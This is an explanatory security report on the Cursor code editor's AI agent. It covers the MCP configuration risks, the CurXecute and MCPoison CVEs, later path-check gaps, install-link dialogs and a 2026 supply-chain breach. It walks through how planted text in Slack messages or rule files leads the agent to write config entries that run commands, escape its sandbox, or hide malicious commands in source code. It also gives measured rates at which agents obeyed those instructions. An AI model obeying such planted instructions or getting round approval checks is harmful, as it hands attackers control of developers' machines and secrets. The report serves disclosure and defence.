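# Security flaws and prompt injection risks in the Cursor code editor

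## How Cursor's agent works and where an attacker can reach it

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands to carry out a request. The editor is a modified copy, or "fork", of Microsoft's free editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), according to VIPS's *Creativity · MCP*. Anysphere first released Cursor in March 2023, according to *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, a guide by the security firm Tenable to two of the editor's flaws. By January 2025 Cursor had over a million users. Anysphere said that more than half of the Fortune 500 used it, and named NVIDIA, Uber and Adobe among its customers.

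SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing reported in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor confirmed the sale. Anysphere continues as a subsidiary. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX said that it had rewritten the program from scratch, but that the core experience, including the code editor and the agent sessions, was unchanged. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) also reported that the product keeps its agent "harness", the software that gives the model tools and carries out its calls. The research and vulnerability records of 2025 all use the name Cursor.

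### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Cursor to find out why invoice totals are off by a cent and fix the problem. Cursor sends that message to a language model, along with its own standing instructions, some context from the project and a list of tools. A tool is a function in Cursor's software, such as searching the code, reading or editing a file, or running a terminal command. The model can only produce text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request, known as a tool call. Cursor's software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

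In the invoice example, the agent might search for the word "total", read three files, find that the code rounds too early, change one line, and propose a command that runs the project's tests. Cursor could stop and ask the user at any of these steps, and its documentation page *Agent Security* lists where it does.

Cursor's agent can read files, search code and edit most files in the workspace (the project folder that the developer has open) without approval. Its edits save to disk immediately, before anyone reviews them. Cursor advises developers to use version control so that they can undo changes. It also warns about auto-reload, a common setup in which a running program restarts whenever its files change, because the agent's edits may run before the developer can review them. The agent needs approval to change configuration files, connect to outside tools and, by default, run terminal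 commands.

Cursor's choice of where to draw the lines is understandable, because an agent that asked permission for every file it read would be unusable, and most edits are harmless until something runs them. But the scheme relies on Cursor being able to tell an edit from a command, and editing some files can amount to running a command because the editor itself runs what they contain.

The rule on terminal commands has also loosened. On 29 May 2026 Cursor introduced a mode named Auto-review and made it the recommended default, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* gives the order of its checks:

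- If the call is on the allowlist, a list of actions that the user has approved in advance, it runs immediately.
- If it is a command that can work inside a sandbox, it runs there. A sandbox is a restricted environment: the command can change files in the project, but it can't write to certain protected paths (Cursor's own sensitive configuration files among them) or contact arbitrary addresses on the network.
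- Anything else goes to a classifier, a second and smaller language model, which can allow the call, send the agent off to try another approach, or have Cursor ask the user.

In the recommended mode, many commands now run without asking the user, so *Agent Security*, which still gives manual approval as the default for terminal commands, doesn't quite match how that mode works. This isn't necessarily less safe, because people who see dozens of prompts a day stop reading them, while a sandbox applies the same limits every time. The classifier is the weaker part. Cursor writes that it "can make mistakes", in both directions. To judge a call, it can read files on the developer's machine, such as the script a command would run, so an attacker's text may reach the classifier too.

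Cursor has never presented these controls as foolproof. An older version of Cursor's *Agent Security* described the allowlist as "not a security guarantee" and added that "bypasses are possible". This is true of any such list, because the same command can be written in many ways and a program with a harmless-looking name can often start another one. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to the documentation, dates a rewording to 23 June 2026. The disclaimer now also covers the classifier, and calls both it and the allowlist "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The older text also told users never to choose "Run Everything", the mode that skips all the checks. *Run Modes* now offers it to people who accept the risk and want no prompts.

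### MCP, and why a settings file can run a program

Cursor's built-in tools give the agent access to the project and the web. To reach anything else, the agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI agents to outside tools and data through small programs called MCP servers. One server might let the agent read a team's chat messages in Slack, another might let it access the team's database, and a third might let it look up design documents.

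Cursor learns which servers to use from a configuration file, mcp.json. Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives two places for it. A copy in the project's folder applies to that project, and a copy in the user's home directory applies everywhere. For a server that runs on the developer's own machine, the entry contains a command, any arguments that go with it, and settings such as the key to an online service. Cursor runs the command, which starts the server, and then begins exchanging messages with it. (An entry for a remote server has a web address instead and starts nothing locally.)

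An entry in mcp.json therefore causes Cursor to run a program with the user's permissions, though it looks like a preference. The format doesn't ensure that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the connection fails, but only after the program has run. Anyone who can write to the file and get Cursor to act on it can run commands on the user's computer.

The project copy of mcp.json matters most here because it is shared along with the project's code. Developers keep a project's code and settings together in a repository, a folder that they usually share and copy through a service such as GitHub. VIPS lists this as a feature, since a team can check one mcp.json into the repository and everybody gets the same tools. This is convenient, but it also means that a colleague, an outside contributor or an intruder with a stolen account may be able to change a file that starts programs on other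 people's machines. The approval prompt is what protects those people, and how well it does so depends on exactly what the user approves and what makes Cursor ask again. Cursor warns that MCP servers can "execute code on your behalf" and advises users to install them only from developers they trust.

### Prompt injection

MCP servers also bring in text, which creates a separate risk of prompt injection. A prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives through a message, web page or file, so the attacker doesn't need to use the victim's computer.

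In a harmless hypothetical example of prompt injection, a stranger adds a line near the bottom of a project's notes file asking any AI assistant to mention penguins in its summaries. A developer who has never seen that line asks the agent to summarise the notes, and gets an accurate summary that ends with a remark about penguins. The model has followed the stranger's instruction as well as the developer's, without anyone breaking into anything.

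Prompt injection is possible because the language model receives Cursor's standing instructions, the developer's request, file contents and tool replies as one long sequence. Cursor can mark where each part begins and ends, and AI companies train models to give the user's words more weight than a file's. But the markers are also just input, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will favor the user. Nothing inside the model stops a file's text from affecting its output, and blocking that effect entirely would defeat the purpose of including the file.

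Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text.

The agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because developers want it to follow some of them, such as a project's setup guide or the steps to reproduce a fault in a bug report. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user intended, and often neither is clear from the text. Better training makes models harder to manipulate, but an attacker can reword a message and try again, and even a low success rate can mean many successful attacks across a million users. This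 is why security depends so heavily on the checks outside the model (the approvals and the sandbox).

### Text that persuades, files that execute

An attacker can reach a developer through Cursor by planting text for the model or settings for the editor. Which defences work depends on which of these the attacker plants.

Planted text has no effect until a model reads it, and the attack succeeds only if the text leads the model to make the tool call the attacker wanted. Success is uncertain because the model may ignore the text, the classifier may block the call, or the user may reject it.

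The editor routinely acts on certain files in a project folder, such as mcp.json, through ordinary program code that doesn't involve the model. If an attacker plants a command in one of these files and the editor's rules permit it, the command runs every time, so a more careful model would not help. The only effective defense is for the editor to check, before it acts, that the user has approved that file, from that source, in its current form.

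In CurXecute, one of the flaws from 2025, a message prompted the agent to change mcp.json, and Cursor then ran what the file contained. MCPoison, another flaw, needed only a changed configuration file. An attacker also needs only a changed configuration file when Workspace Trust is off, as it is by default in Cursor. This feature, inherited from VS Code, restricts what a folder can run until the user confirms that they trust it.

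### What is on a developer's machine

In all of these cases the attacker's goal is remote code execution, which means running commands of their choice on the victim's machine from elsewhere. Such commands normally have the same permissions as the user. On a developer's computer, they can therefore reach the source code, which may be a company's main asset, and the keys and passwords usually stored there for cloud servers, databases and online services. Entries in mcp.json have a field for such keys, which is one reason Cursor recommends keys with as few permissions as possible.

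By default, the agent can also read files outside the project without asking. Cursor added a stricter option, which asks first, only on 1 October 2026.

An attacker who controls one developer's computer may also be able to slip a change into software that thousands of people install, and those people will have no reason to suspect it. A careless click by a Cursor user can therefore do more harm than one on most office computers.

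### How researchers report flaws

Researchers who find a flaw of this kind usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the vendor privately, give it time to prepare a fix (90 days is a common limit), and publish the details only afterwards. The delay is meant to keep attackers from learning how to exploit the flaw while every user is still exposed. Cursor asks people to report security flaws by email rather than through its public issue tracker on GitHub. It promises to acknowledge reports within five business days and to email all users about critical incidents, according to *Agent Security*.

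Once a fix exists, the vendor normally publishes a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. CurXecute is CVE-2025-54135 and MCPoison is CVE-2025-54136. Tenable dates the private report of CurXecute to 7 July 2025 and its publication to 1 August, 25 days later.

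Most entries also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. A formula calculates it from the scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether the victim has to do something first, and how much damage follows. Tenable lists CurXecute at 8.5 and MCPoison at 7.2, both in the "high" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. The score reflects how bad a successful attack would be and how hard it is to carry out, but not how likely anyone is to try. Two scorers can give the same flaw different scores. Tenable judged that the severity of both flaws depended on context.

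Some vendors pay for reports through a bug bounty, a programme with set prices and rules about which kinds of flaw qualify. These rules often cause disputes, because a vendor may reply that the reported behaviour is intended or that the user accepted the risk. The vendor then often provides no payment, advisory or patch, and the researcher can do little except publish the finding and let users judge.

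## CurXecute: a planted message that could run commands

On 1 August 2025 the security firm Aim Security published an attack on Cursor that started with a chat message and ended with a command running on the developer's computer. Aim named the flaw CurXecute. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, described a demonstration built around the workplace chat service Slack:

1. A developer connects Cursor to Slack by adding an MCP server for it through the editor's own menus.
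2. An attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, with text in it meant for a language model.
3. The developer opens a new chat in Cursor and asks the agent to summarise their Slack messages.
4. The agent fetches the messages, and the attacker's text leads it to suggest an "improvement" to mcp.json, namely one more entry in the list of servers.
5. Cursor saves the suggested edit to disk and starts the new entry by running the command in it. The developer hasn't yet had a chance to accept or reject the edit.

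The command in the demonstration only created an empty file in the developer's home folder, which is enough to prove that a command ran, but a real attacker could have chosen a harmful one. Rejecting the edit made no difference, because the program had already started. The developer's only arguable mistake was connecting Slack to the code editor.

A "public" Slack channel is open only to members of that organisation's or community's Slack, so this attacker would have needed an account there. Aim's other examples of possible entry points include issue trackers, customer support inboxes and search engines, where strangers can often place text. Abu gave no figure for how often the model followed the planted message.

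### Two accounts of the missing check

Aim blamed the combination of two behaviours. Cursor wrote the agent's suggested edits to disk before the user had accepted or rejected them, and it started any new entry in mcp.json without asking. Aim was describing the mcp.json file in the user's home directory.

Cursor gives a narrower description of the flaw in the CVE entry, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces. The agent could write files in the open project without the user's approval, unless it was editing an existing dotfile (a file or folder whose name begins with a dot and which, by convention, holds settings). Creating a new dotfile needed no approval. The project's mcp.json sits in a folder called .cursor, so if a project had no mcp.json, an injected instruction could have the agent create one, and Cursor would run what it contained.

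These accounts imply different fixes. By Cursor's account, the approval rule worked for edits to protected files but didn't cover creating them, so the fix is to require approval for both. By Aim's account, Cursor applied the edit before the user accepted it, so it should either hold the edit until the user accepts it or ask before starting a server it hasn't seen before. Asking before the server starts works however the entry got into the file, while a check on the agent's writes works only if it recognises every write that matters.

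The accounts also differ on who was exposed. A developer whose project already had an mcp.json would have been safe from the attack in Cursor's entry, but the one Aim described worked whether or not the file existed. Both could be right, since the project's copy and the home copy are different files and the rule on dotfiles may never have covered the home copy. Neither Aim nor Cursor publicly explained the difference. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reported both explanations without choosing between them.

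Cursor's later behaviour fits its own account better. It kept the design Aim criticised, which writes ordinary edits to disk before review, but made a stronger exception for configuration files. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it makes security depend heavily on that exception.

Cursor had some warning in April 2025, when it fixed a flaw that let the agent write files outside the open project. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32018* (2025) reproduces the official description, which called exploitation "highly impractical in real-world scenarios" because the attack needed deliberate prompting and the user would probably notice the edit on screen. Three months later, Aim supplied the prompting through a Slack message, and the user would have seen the edit too late to stop the attack.

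### Dates, fixed version and score

Aim reported the flaw privately on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch into its main code the next day. Users had to wait for the fix until Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2025). Aim published a description of the attack three days later, when anyone who hadn't updated was still running a vulnerable version. The CVE entry followed on 5 August.

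Sources differ on the first safe version. Aim, The Hacker News and SecurityWeek give 1.3. The CVE entry lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected, and AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* also gives 1.3.9 as the patched version. Cursor built 1.3.9 on the evening of 1 August, the day Aim published, according to version details that a user pasted into a forum complaint, *Cursor Review Changes Is Broken in 1.3.9*.

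The fix most likely shipped in 1.3, three weeks after Cursor merged it, and whoever filled in the advisory probably entered the newest build at the time. AhnLab's range of affected versions supports this, since it stops at 1.2.1. But the first fix may have been incomplete, and 1.3.9 may have finished it. Nothing public rules that out, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum for this flaw.

Aim and most of the press gave CurXecute a CVSS score of 8.6, while Tenable gave 8.5. The 8.6 looks like an error. Both scores use the same CVSS ratings, which describe a network attack that is hard to carry out, needs only low privileges and no action from the victim, and has a high impact that spreads beyond the vulnerable program. For those ratings, the published formula gives about 8.45, which the CVSS rules round up to 8.5.

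The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the flaw a 9.8 in its own assessment, well above both figures. It rated the attack as easy and as needing no privileges. The score depends a lot on which entry point the scorer has in mind, since an attacker needs an account to post in a company's Slack but may not need one to file a public bug report.

No known attack used CurXecute against real victims before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 5 August 2025. A statistical forecast dated 19 October 2026 on GCVE's page gives about a 1.8% chance of exploitation over the following month.

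### Later gaps in the protection of sensitive files

After CurXecute, Cursor's defence depended on recognising when the agent was about to write to a sensitive file and asking the user first. Researchers kept finding writes to such files that Cursor didn't recognise.

One such gap became public on 3 October 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025), Cursor versions up to 1.6.23 used a case-sensitive check to decide whether a file was protected. Windows and macOS ignore case in file names by default. Cursor could therefore treat a differently capitalized path as a new, harmless file when the operating system would write to the real mcp.json, and an injected instruction could again lead to remote code execution. Lakera, the security firm whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the flaw, wrote that version 1.7 fixed it by converting paths to a standard form and ignoring case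 when comparing them.

NVD's *CVE-2025-61590 Detail* describes a different omission, also fixed in 1.7. Cursor inherited VS Code's workspace files, which record a session's folders and preferences. Cursor had already closed one route to code execution through editor settings (CVE-2025-54130), but the agent could still write to workspace files, which hold much the same settings. The check compared file names correctly, but its list of protected files left out workspace files.

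Some related flaws remained after version 1.7. Cursor could detect disguised paths to protected files, but on Windows it missed them when they used backslashes, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64107 Detail*. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0. Its separate command-line agent also had the capital-letters problem, and NVD's *CVE-2025-61593 Detail* noted on 3 October 2025 that a fix was in the code but not yet released.

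Most of these flaws arose because Cursor checked the file name that the agent supplied, while the operating system decides which file a name refers to, and many names can refer to the same file. Lakera, which sells AI security products, concluded that guardrails should look at intent rather than syntax. Its own discovery doesn't support that conclusion very well, because a more careful comparison of file names fixed the flaw. Judging intent would also require another fallible model. Lakera's claim that protecting a list of sensitive names isn't enough is better supported, as the forgotten workspace files show. An editor that can run programs from many settings files needs either a complete list of those files or a check at the point where it runs something.

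In 2026 Cato Networks also reported two flaws that let an injected prompt escape the agent's sandbox. Cursor fixed both in version 3.0, released on 2 April, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). Cursor handled this report much less smoothly than CurXecute, which it patched in one day. By Cato's account, which Anti-Abuse carried, Cato reported the flaws on 19 February and Cursor rejected the report four days later, saying its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. Cursor reopened the case after Cato escalated it on 26 February.

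Cursor's first answer to Cato is hard to reconcile with its response to CurXecute. Aim's attack had also delivered hostile text through an ordinary MCP server, and Cursor had issued an advisory for it. However, only Cato's account of the exchange is public, and Cursor later reversed its decision.

### How often planted text succeeds

Aim showed that the attack could work, but not how reliably a model follows planted instructions. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant that runs in VS Code.

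The researchers put their attacks in rule files rather than chat messages. Rule files hold a developer's standing guidance for the agent, such as how to name things or which libraries to prefer. Developers often copy these files from the internet, so an attacker could plausibly add malicious instructions to one. The researchers took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with an open-source project. They then wrote 314 malicious instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and inserted them into the files one at a time. A script opened the editor and asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and the researchers logged every command that ran.

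With Cursor choosing the model itself, its "Auto" setting, the attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the project. On one of the five projects the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the same paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
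| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Success also varied with the attacker's aim. Across the five projects, instructions to explore the machine worked 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for instructions to collect passwords and keys and 55.6% for instructions to send data out.

These rates are high partly because the researchers turned on automatic running of commands and removed all limits, so commands ran without an approval prompt. They were measuring whether the model would obey, so the rates are little help in judging whether Cursor's checks would have stopped it. A rule file is also more useful to an attacker than a Slack message, since its whole purpose is to instruct the agent. I would expect lower rates for text arriving through a chat summary, but the experiment didn't test that.

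The scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if the agent's commands even partly matched the malicious aim. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successes in it had carried out the whole attack. They ran each test only once, on Cursor 1.2.2, which predates the CurXecute fix. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for the models developers use now.

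Some of the smaller tests are more informative than the headline rate. In a set of 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded whichever version of the request the developer made. How the attacker presented the instruction mattered much more. With two rewordings, 17 and 19 attacks still worked, but with two others, which removed much of the framing, only zero and one did. The models evidently had some resistance, but rewording could overcome it.

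Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't depend on commands running automatically. They tried to get the agent to put the harmful commands into the project's source code, where they would run the next time the developer started the program. The code contained the commands in 277 of 314 attempts. An approval prompt for terminal commands offers little protection here, because the developer believes they are running their own work.

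### Is the pattern intrinsic to agents?

Abu argued that CurXecute was one example of a general problem. Because a model's output steers what an agent does, he wrote, the pattern "is intrinsic and keeps resurfacing across multiple platforms", and so "robust runtime guardrails remain essential even after patches". In the same sentence, he added that Aim sells such guardrails. Aim had an obvious interest in readers concluding that patches aren't enough, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

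The claim that such flaws resurface holds up. Two months before CurXecute, Aim had disclosed EchoLeak, in which a single incoming email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. More than a year later, *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported a class of flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could steal credentials, read local files and get agents to switch off their own safeguards. Different companies make these products, so carelessness at Cursor can't be the whole explanation.

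Any agent that reads outside text is open to injection, but "intrinsic" is too strong a word for the rest of the chain. CurXecute also needed Cursor to start a program, without asking anyone, from a file the agent had just written. Cursor could change that design decision without improving the model. In Liu and colleagues' table, Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.1% of the attacks inside Cursor and 52.2% inside Copilot, so the software around a model also seems to affect how often it follows injected instructions.

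An approval prompt before Cursor started the new server would have stopped the Slack demonstration if the developer had read the prompt and refused, even if the model had followed the planted message every time. Aim's case for an extra layer of monitoring is therefore weaker than its case that injection will continue.

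## MCPoison: an approved tool that could be changed afterwards

In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Check Point found that Cursor prompted users only once to approve each MCP server in a shared project. After that, it ran whatever command was listed under the server's name in mcp.json, even if the command had changed since the user approved it. Check Point named the flaw MCPoison and published it on 5 August 2025, four days after Aim published CurXecute.

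### How the swap works

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, described an attack by someone who shares a project with the victim:

1. The attacker adds an MCP server to the project's mcp.json. Its command is harmless, such as one that prints a line of text.
2. A colleague downloads the latest version of the project and opens it. Cursor asks whether to allow the new server, and the colleague agrees.
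3. The attacker edits the entry, keeping the server's name but replacing its command.
4. The colleague downloads the change along with everyone else's work. Cursor finds a name that it already has approval for, and runs the new command without asking.

Cursor then ran the command every time the colleague opened the project. In the demonstration, the replacement command connected the colleague's machine to the attacker's and let the attacker run further commands. If the colleague closed that connection, reopening the project restored it.

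MCPoison does not require an attacker to deceive a language model, and the command runs even if the developer never types a request to the agent. The success rates that Liu and colleagues measured for planted instructions therefore don't apply to MCPoison, which worked every time its conditions held.

Aim had found that Cursor started a new server listed in the home copy of mcp.json without asking. Cursor may have treated that copy differently from the project's copy. Cursor's own entry for CurXecute concerns the project's copy, so it is harder than Aim's finding to reconcile with the first-time prompt that Check Point saw.

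### What the attacker needs, and how severe that makes it

According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), which reproduces Cursor's description of the flaw, the victim must already have approved an MCP server, and the attacker must be able to change its entry, either through write access to the repository branch the victim uses or by editing files on the victim's machine. The approved server needn't be the attacker's own, so an intruder with a stolen account could take over a legitimate entry that the whole team approved months earlier and skip the first two steps.

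These conditions explain most of the disagreement over severity. Cursor scored the flaw at 7.2 in its advisory, while the NVD gave it 8.8. The scores differ only because Cursor rated the privileges an attacker needs as high and the NVD rated them as low. The low rating fits a company where every developer can write to the shared repository, since an attacker then needs only an ordinary account. In an open-source project where a few maintainers review each change before accepting it, the high rating fits better.

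Both scorers also rated the attack as needing no action from the victim, which is debatable because the victim has to approve a server first. If the advisory had counted that approval, its CVSS score would have been 6.8, which is "medium".

Check Point's company post, *CVE-2025-54136*, called the flaw "critical". That is wrong as a CVSS rating, because the critical band starts at 9.0 and both of the flaw's scores are lower. The word is easier to defend as a description of the damage, since CISA rated the technical impact as "total" and the attacker gets repeated access to a developer's machine. But CISA also judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, and it recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 4 August 2025. An attacker needs a foothold in each team they target, so MCPoison suits a patient intruder or a disloyal colleague much better than someone attacking many strangers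 at once.

A statistical forecast on GCVE's page, dated 8 November 2026, nevertheless gives about a 31.5% chance of exploitation over the following month, compared with 1.8% for CurXecute. The forecast doesn't estimate any one team's risk, and a team that has updated Cursor is no longer exposed to this flaw.

### Whether a collaborator's change counts as an attack

Anthropic, which makes the rival coding agent Claude Code, responded differently to a report of nearly the same behaviour. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt found that two versions of Claude Code also stored only the name of an approved server, and showed that he could replace the command without triggering a new prompt. Anthropic closed his report without treating it as a vulnerability. It reasoned that a user who trusts a project also trusts the continuing integrity of its files, and that anyone who can change those files already has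 significant trust within the project.

This argument has some merit. A collaborator who can edit mcp.json can usually edit the project's source code too, and the victim will probably run that code eventually. On this view, MCPoison gives a malicious colleague little they didn't already have.

Cursor's decision to treat the behaviour as a flaw still seems the better one. People can normally open a project to read it without running it, but with MCPoison, opening a project could run a changed command. Belt pointed out that reviewers often overlook changes to configuration files, so a changed command may reach a team's machines more easily than a suspicious change to the code. Most importantly, when a prompt shows a command, users think they are approving that command. If approval covers anything a colleague later puts under the same name, the prompt should make that clear.

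### The fix, and what a second prompt achieves

Check Point reported MCPoison to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so users had no reason to rush to update. The CVE entry appeared on 1 August.

Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an MCP entry, even an added space, made Cursor ask for approval again. The changed server couldn't start until the user approved it. This fixes the flaw they had found, because an approval now covers only the exact text of the entry, and an attacker can't reuse it for a new command.

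The user still has to read the new prompt and judge it. That is hard because teams change these entries for ordinary reasons, such as moving to a newer version of a tool, and an attacker can make a malicious change look like one of those. Asking for approval of every change, even an added space, is the safe choice, but it adds to the prompts that developers stop reading.

Belt suggested that Claude Code show the user what changed, which would help in Cursor too. One altered word is much easier to spot when the editor marks it than when the user has to remember the old command. He also proposed storing a hash of the approved settings, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. This would have much the same effect as Cursor's fix.

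Neither a hash nor a new prompt protects against changes to the program that the entry runs. Many entries tell the computer to fetch a package from a public registry and run it. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of that package, the text in mcp.json stays as the user approved it, so no prompt appears. The same applies to an entry that starts a script stored in the project, which a collaborator can edit separately. Naming an exact package version in the entry reduces this risk, and so does following Check Point's advice to restrict who can change trusted configuration files. Those restrictions also need to cover any script that the files start.

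### Prompts that hid the command, and a tool that had none

Two flaws that Cursor disclosed in November 2025 concerned the first approval rather than later changes.

One flaw affected install links, which let a web page or message open Cursor and offer to install an MCP server. The user sees a dialog, and the server's command runs if they accept. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) describes how, in versions up to 1.7.28, a crafted link could bypass the standard warning and hide the command. The security start-up Cyata found the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) reported that the dialog could appear to be installing Playwright, a popular tool for automating web browsers, while a different command ran, so even a careful user could not have noticed. The flaw scored 8.8 for severity, since the attacker needed no account but did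 need the victim to click. Cursor patched it within two days of its discovery.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), an earlier version of the same dialog showed the name of the program but not its arguments, the rest of the command, which often determine what the program does. Cursor fixed that flaw in the summer of 2025 by displaying the arguments.

It failed again in 2026. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) reported on 15 July that version 3.9.8, then the latest, displayed the arguments in a one-line box, which could hide part of a long command. Adversa, which sells AI security products, had sent Cursor two reports about install links. Cursor closed both as duplicates, meaning that somebody else had reported the problem first. In one reply Cursor identified the one-line box as the cause and dated the original report to 27 April, so the flaw was still there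 more than two months after that report.

Adversa AI conceded that such links add only modestly to what an attacker can already do, because the victim must click and then approve, and someone who will do both could fall for other tricks. This is a fair reason not to rank the problem above flaws that need no click, but a weaker excuse for leaving the dialog as it was. Wrapping the text to show the whole command is a small change, and without it even a user who reads every prompt can approve something they haven't seen.

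The other flaw was in Cursor's command-line tool, which lets developers use its agent from a terminal without the editor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) describes how the beta version of this tool ran the commands in a project's mcp.json without warning as soon as the developer opened the project. MCPoison required an earlier approval and write access to a shared project, but here an attacker only had to publish a project and get somebody to copy and open it, which is why the flaw scored 8.8.

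The version number of the command-line tool's fix includes the date 17 September 2025, nearly seven weeks before the CVE entry appeared. The fix added a confirmation dialog before any MCP server starts, according to *CVE-2025-64109*, an AI-generated summary from the security firm Wiz. Cursor had therefore already repaired the editor's approval prompt while the command-line tool still lacked one.

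### October 2026: a real attack by another route

The flaws above are known from researchers' demonstrations. On 29 October 2026, an attacker reached Cursor users through stolen credentials. The attack didn't use prompt injection, MCPoison or any other flaw in how Cursor approves MCP servers.

Cursor operates a marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons that run inside the editor. For about 11 hours, the marketplace served some users a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Trade press reports such as *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) called this a supply chain attack, meaning an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust.

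Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that it used for training and running models. By Cursor's account, Fireworks exposed the key, and the attack went on from there:

1. The attacker used the key to copy records of agent sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who hadn't turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on them.
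2. A small number of the records contained passwords or keys that Cursor hadn't removed. With these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used, and took archived source code, customer support data and further credentials.
3. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker put the malicious copies directly into the marketplace's cache, the store of ready copies from which it serves downloads.

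Cursor gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and the copy of the extension there was never altered. Anthropic did not publish the malicious version, and the attack didn't depend on a flaw in its product. As with MCPoison, users received changed contents under a name they had reason to trust. Comparing the cached file with the Open VSX copy would have revealed the swap, but reading MCP prompts carefully would not have helped.

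Cursor said that at most 5,000 users could have received the malicious extension, that the attacker obtained the session records of under 0.05% of users, and that under 0.01% of customers had keys to online services exposed. It also said that the attacker never reached the system it uses to ship the editor, and that it had checked every other extension in the marketplace and found them authentic.

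The malicious extension tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the victim's computer. Cursor's *Security notice*, its first public statement, explained that the remote login would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights that the extension didn't have. The extension still sent the attacker details about the machine, added the attacker's login key and installed scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it. Cursor therefore told affected users to run a clean-up script and replace their passwords and keys.

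In that first notice, Cursor named one malicious version, 2.1.313, and said it had no evidence of others. Its later account added 2.1.312, so users of that version who relied on the first notice could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

The agent contributed to the breach in one indirect way. The files and command output it reads sometimes contain passwords, which then end up in its session records. Cursor kept these records for training and shared them with a supplier, so a key leaked at another company exposed secrets from developers' projects. Cursor has since cut off Fireworks' access to its data and replaced all credentials used in its internal systems. It last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt.

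## Workspace Trust off by default: code that runs when a folder is opened

Cursor ships with Workspace Trust off, so it may run an attacker's command as soon as a developer opens a folder the attacker prepared. The attack doesn't require a model to obey planted text, as CurXecute did, or a developer to have already approved an MCP server, as MCPoison did. Cursor chose this default and kept it through years of warnings, so the dispute is mostly about who should bear the risk of opening a stranger's project.

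### What Workspace Trust restricts

A code editor constantly runs other programs, such as debuggers and tools that check code for mistakes, and files in the project often determine which programs the editor runs and how. Microsoft added Workspace Trust to VS Code in version 1.57, released in 2021. Dias (2021) introduced the feature in *Workspace Trust* by reminding readers how many tools and packages developers get from other people on the internet.

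When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, VS Code puts it in Restricted Mode. The user can still read and edit the files, but VS Code disables or limits the terminal, debugging, AI agents, many extensions and any project settings that could start a program. It lifts these limits once the user says they trust the folder. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* lists the feature as on by default. VS Code used to show a dialog straight away asking whether the user trusted a new folder. It now opens the folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner, which is an improvement because people who only want to read the code don't have to answer anything.

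Restricted Mode also blocks tasks, which are saved commands for jobs such as building the program or starting a test server. Tasks are stored in tasks.json, in a folder that people usually share along with the code. A task's author can set it to run whenever somebody opens the project.

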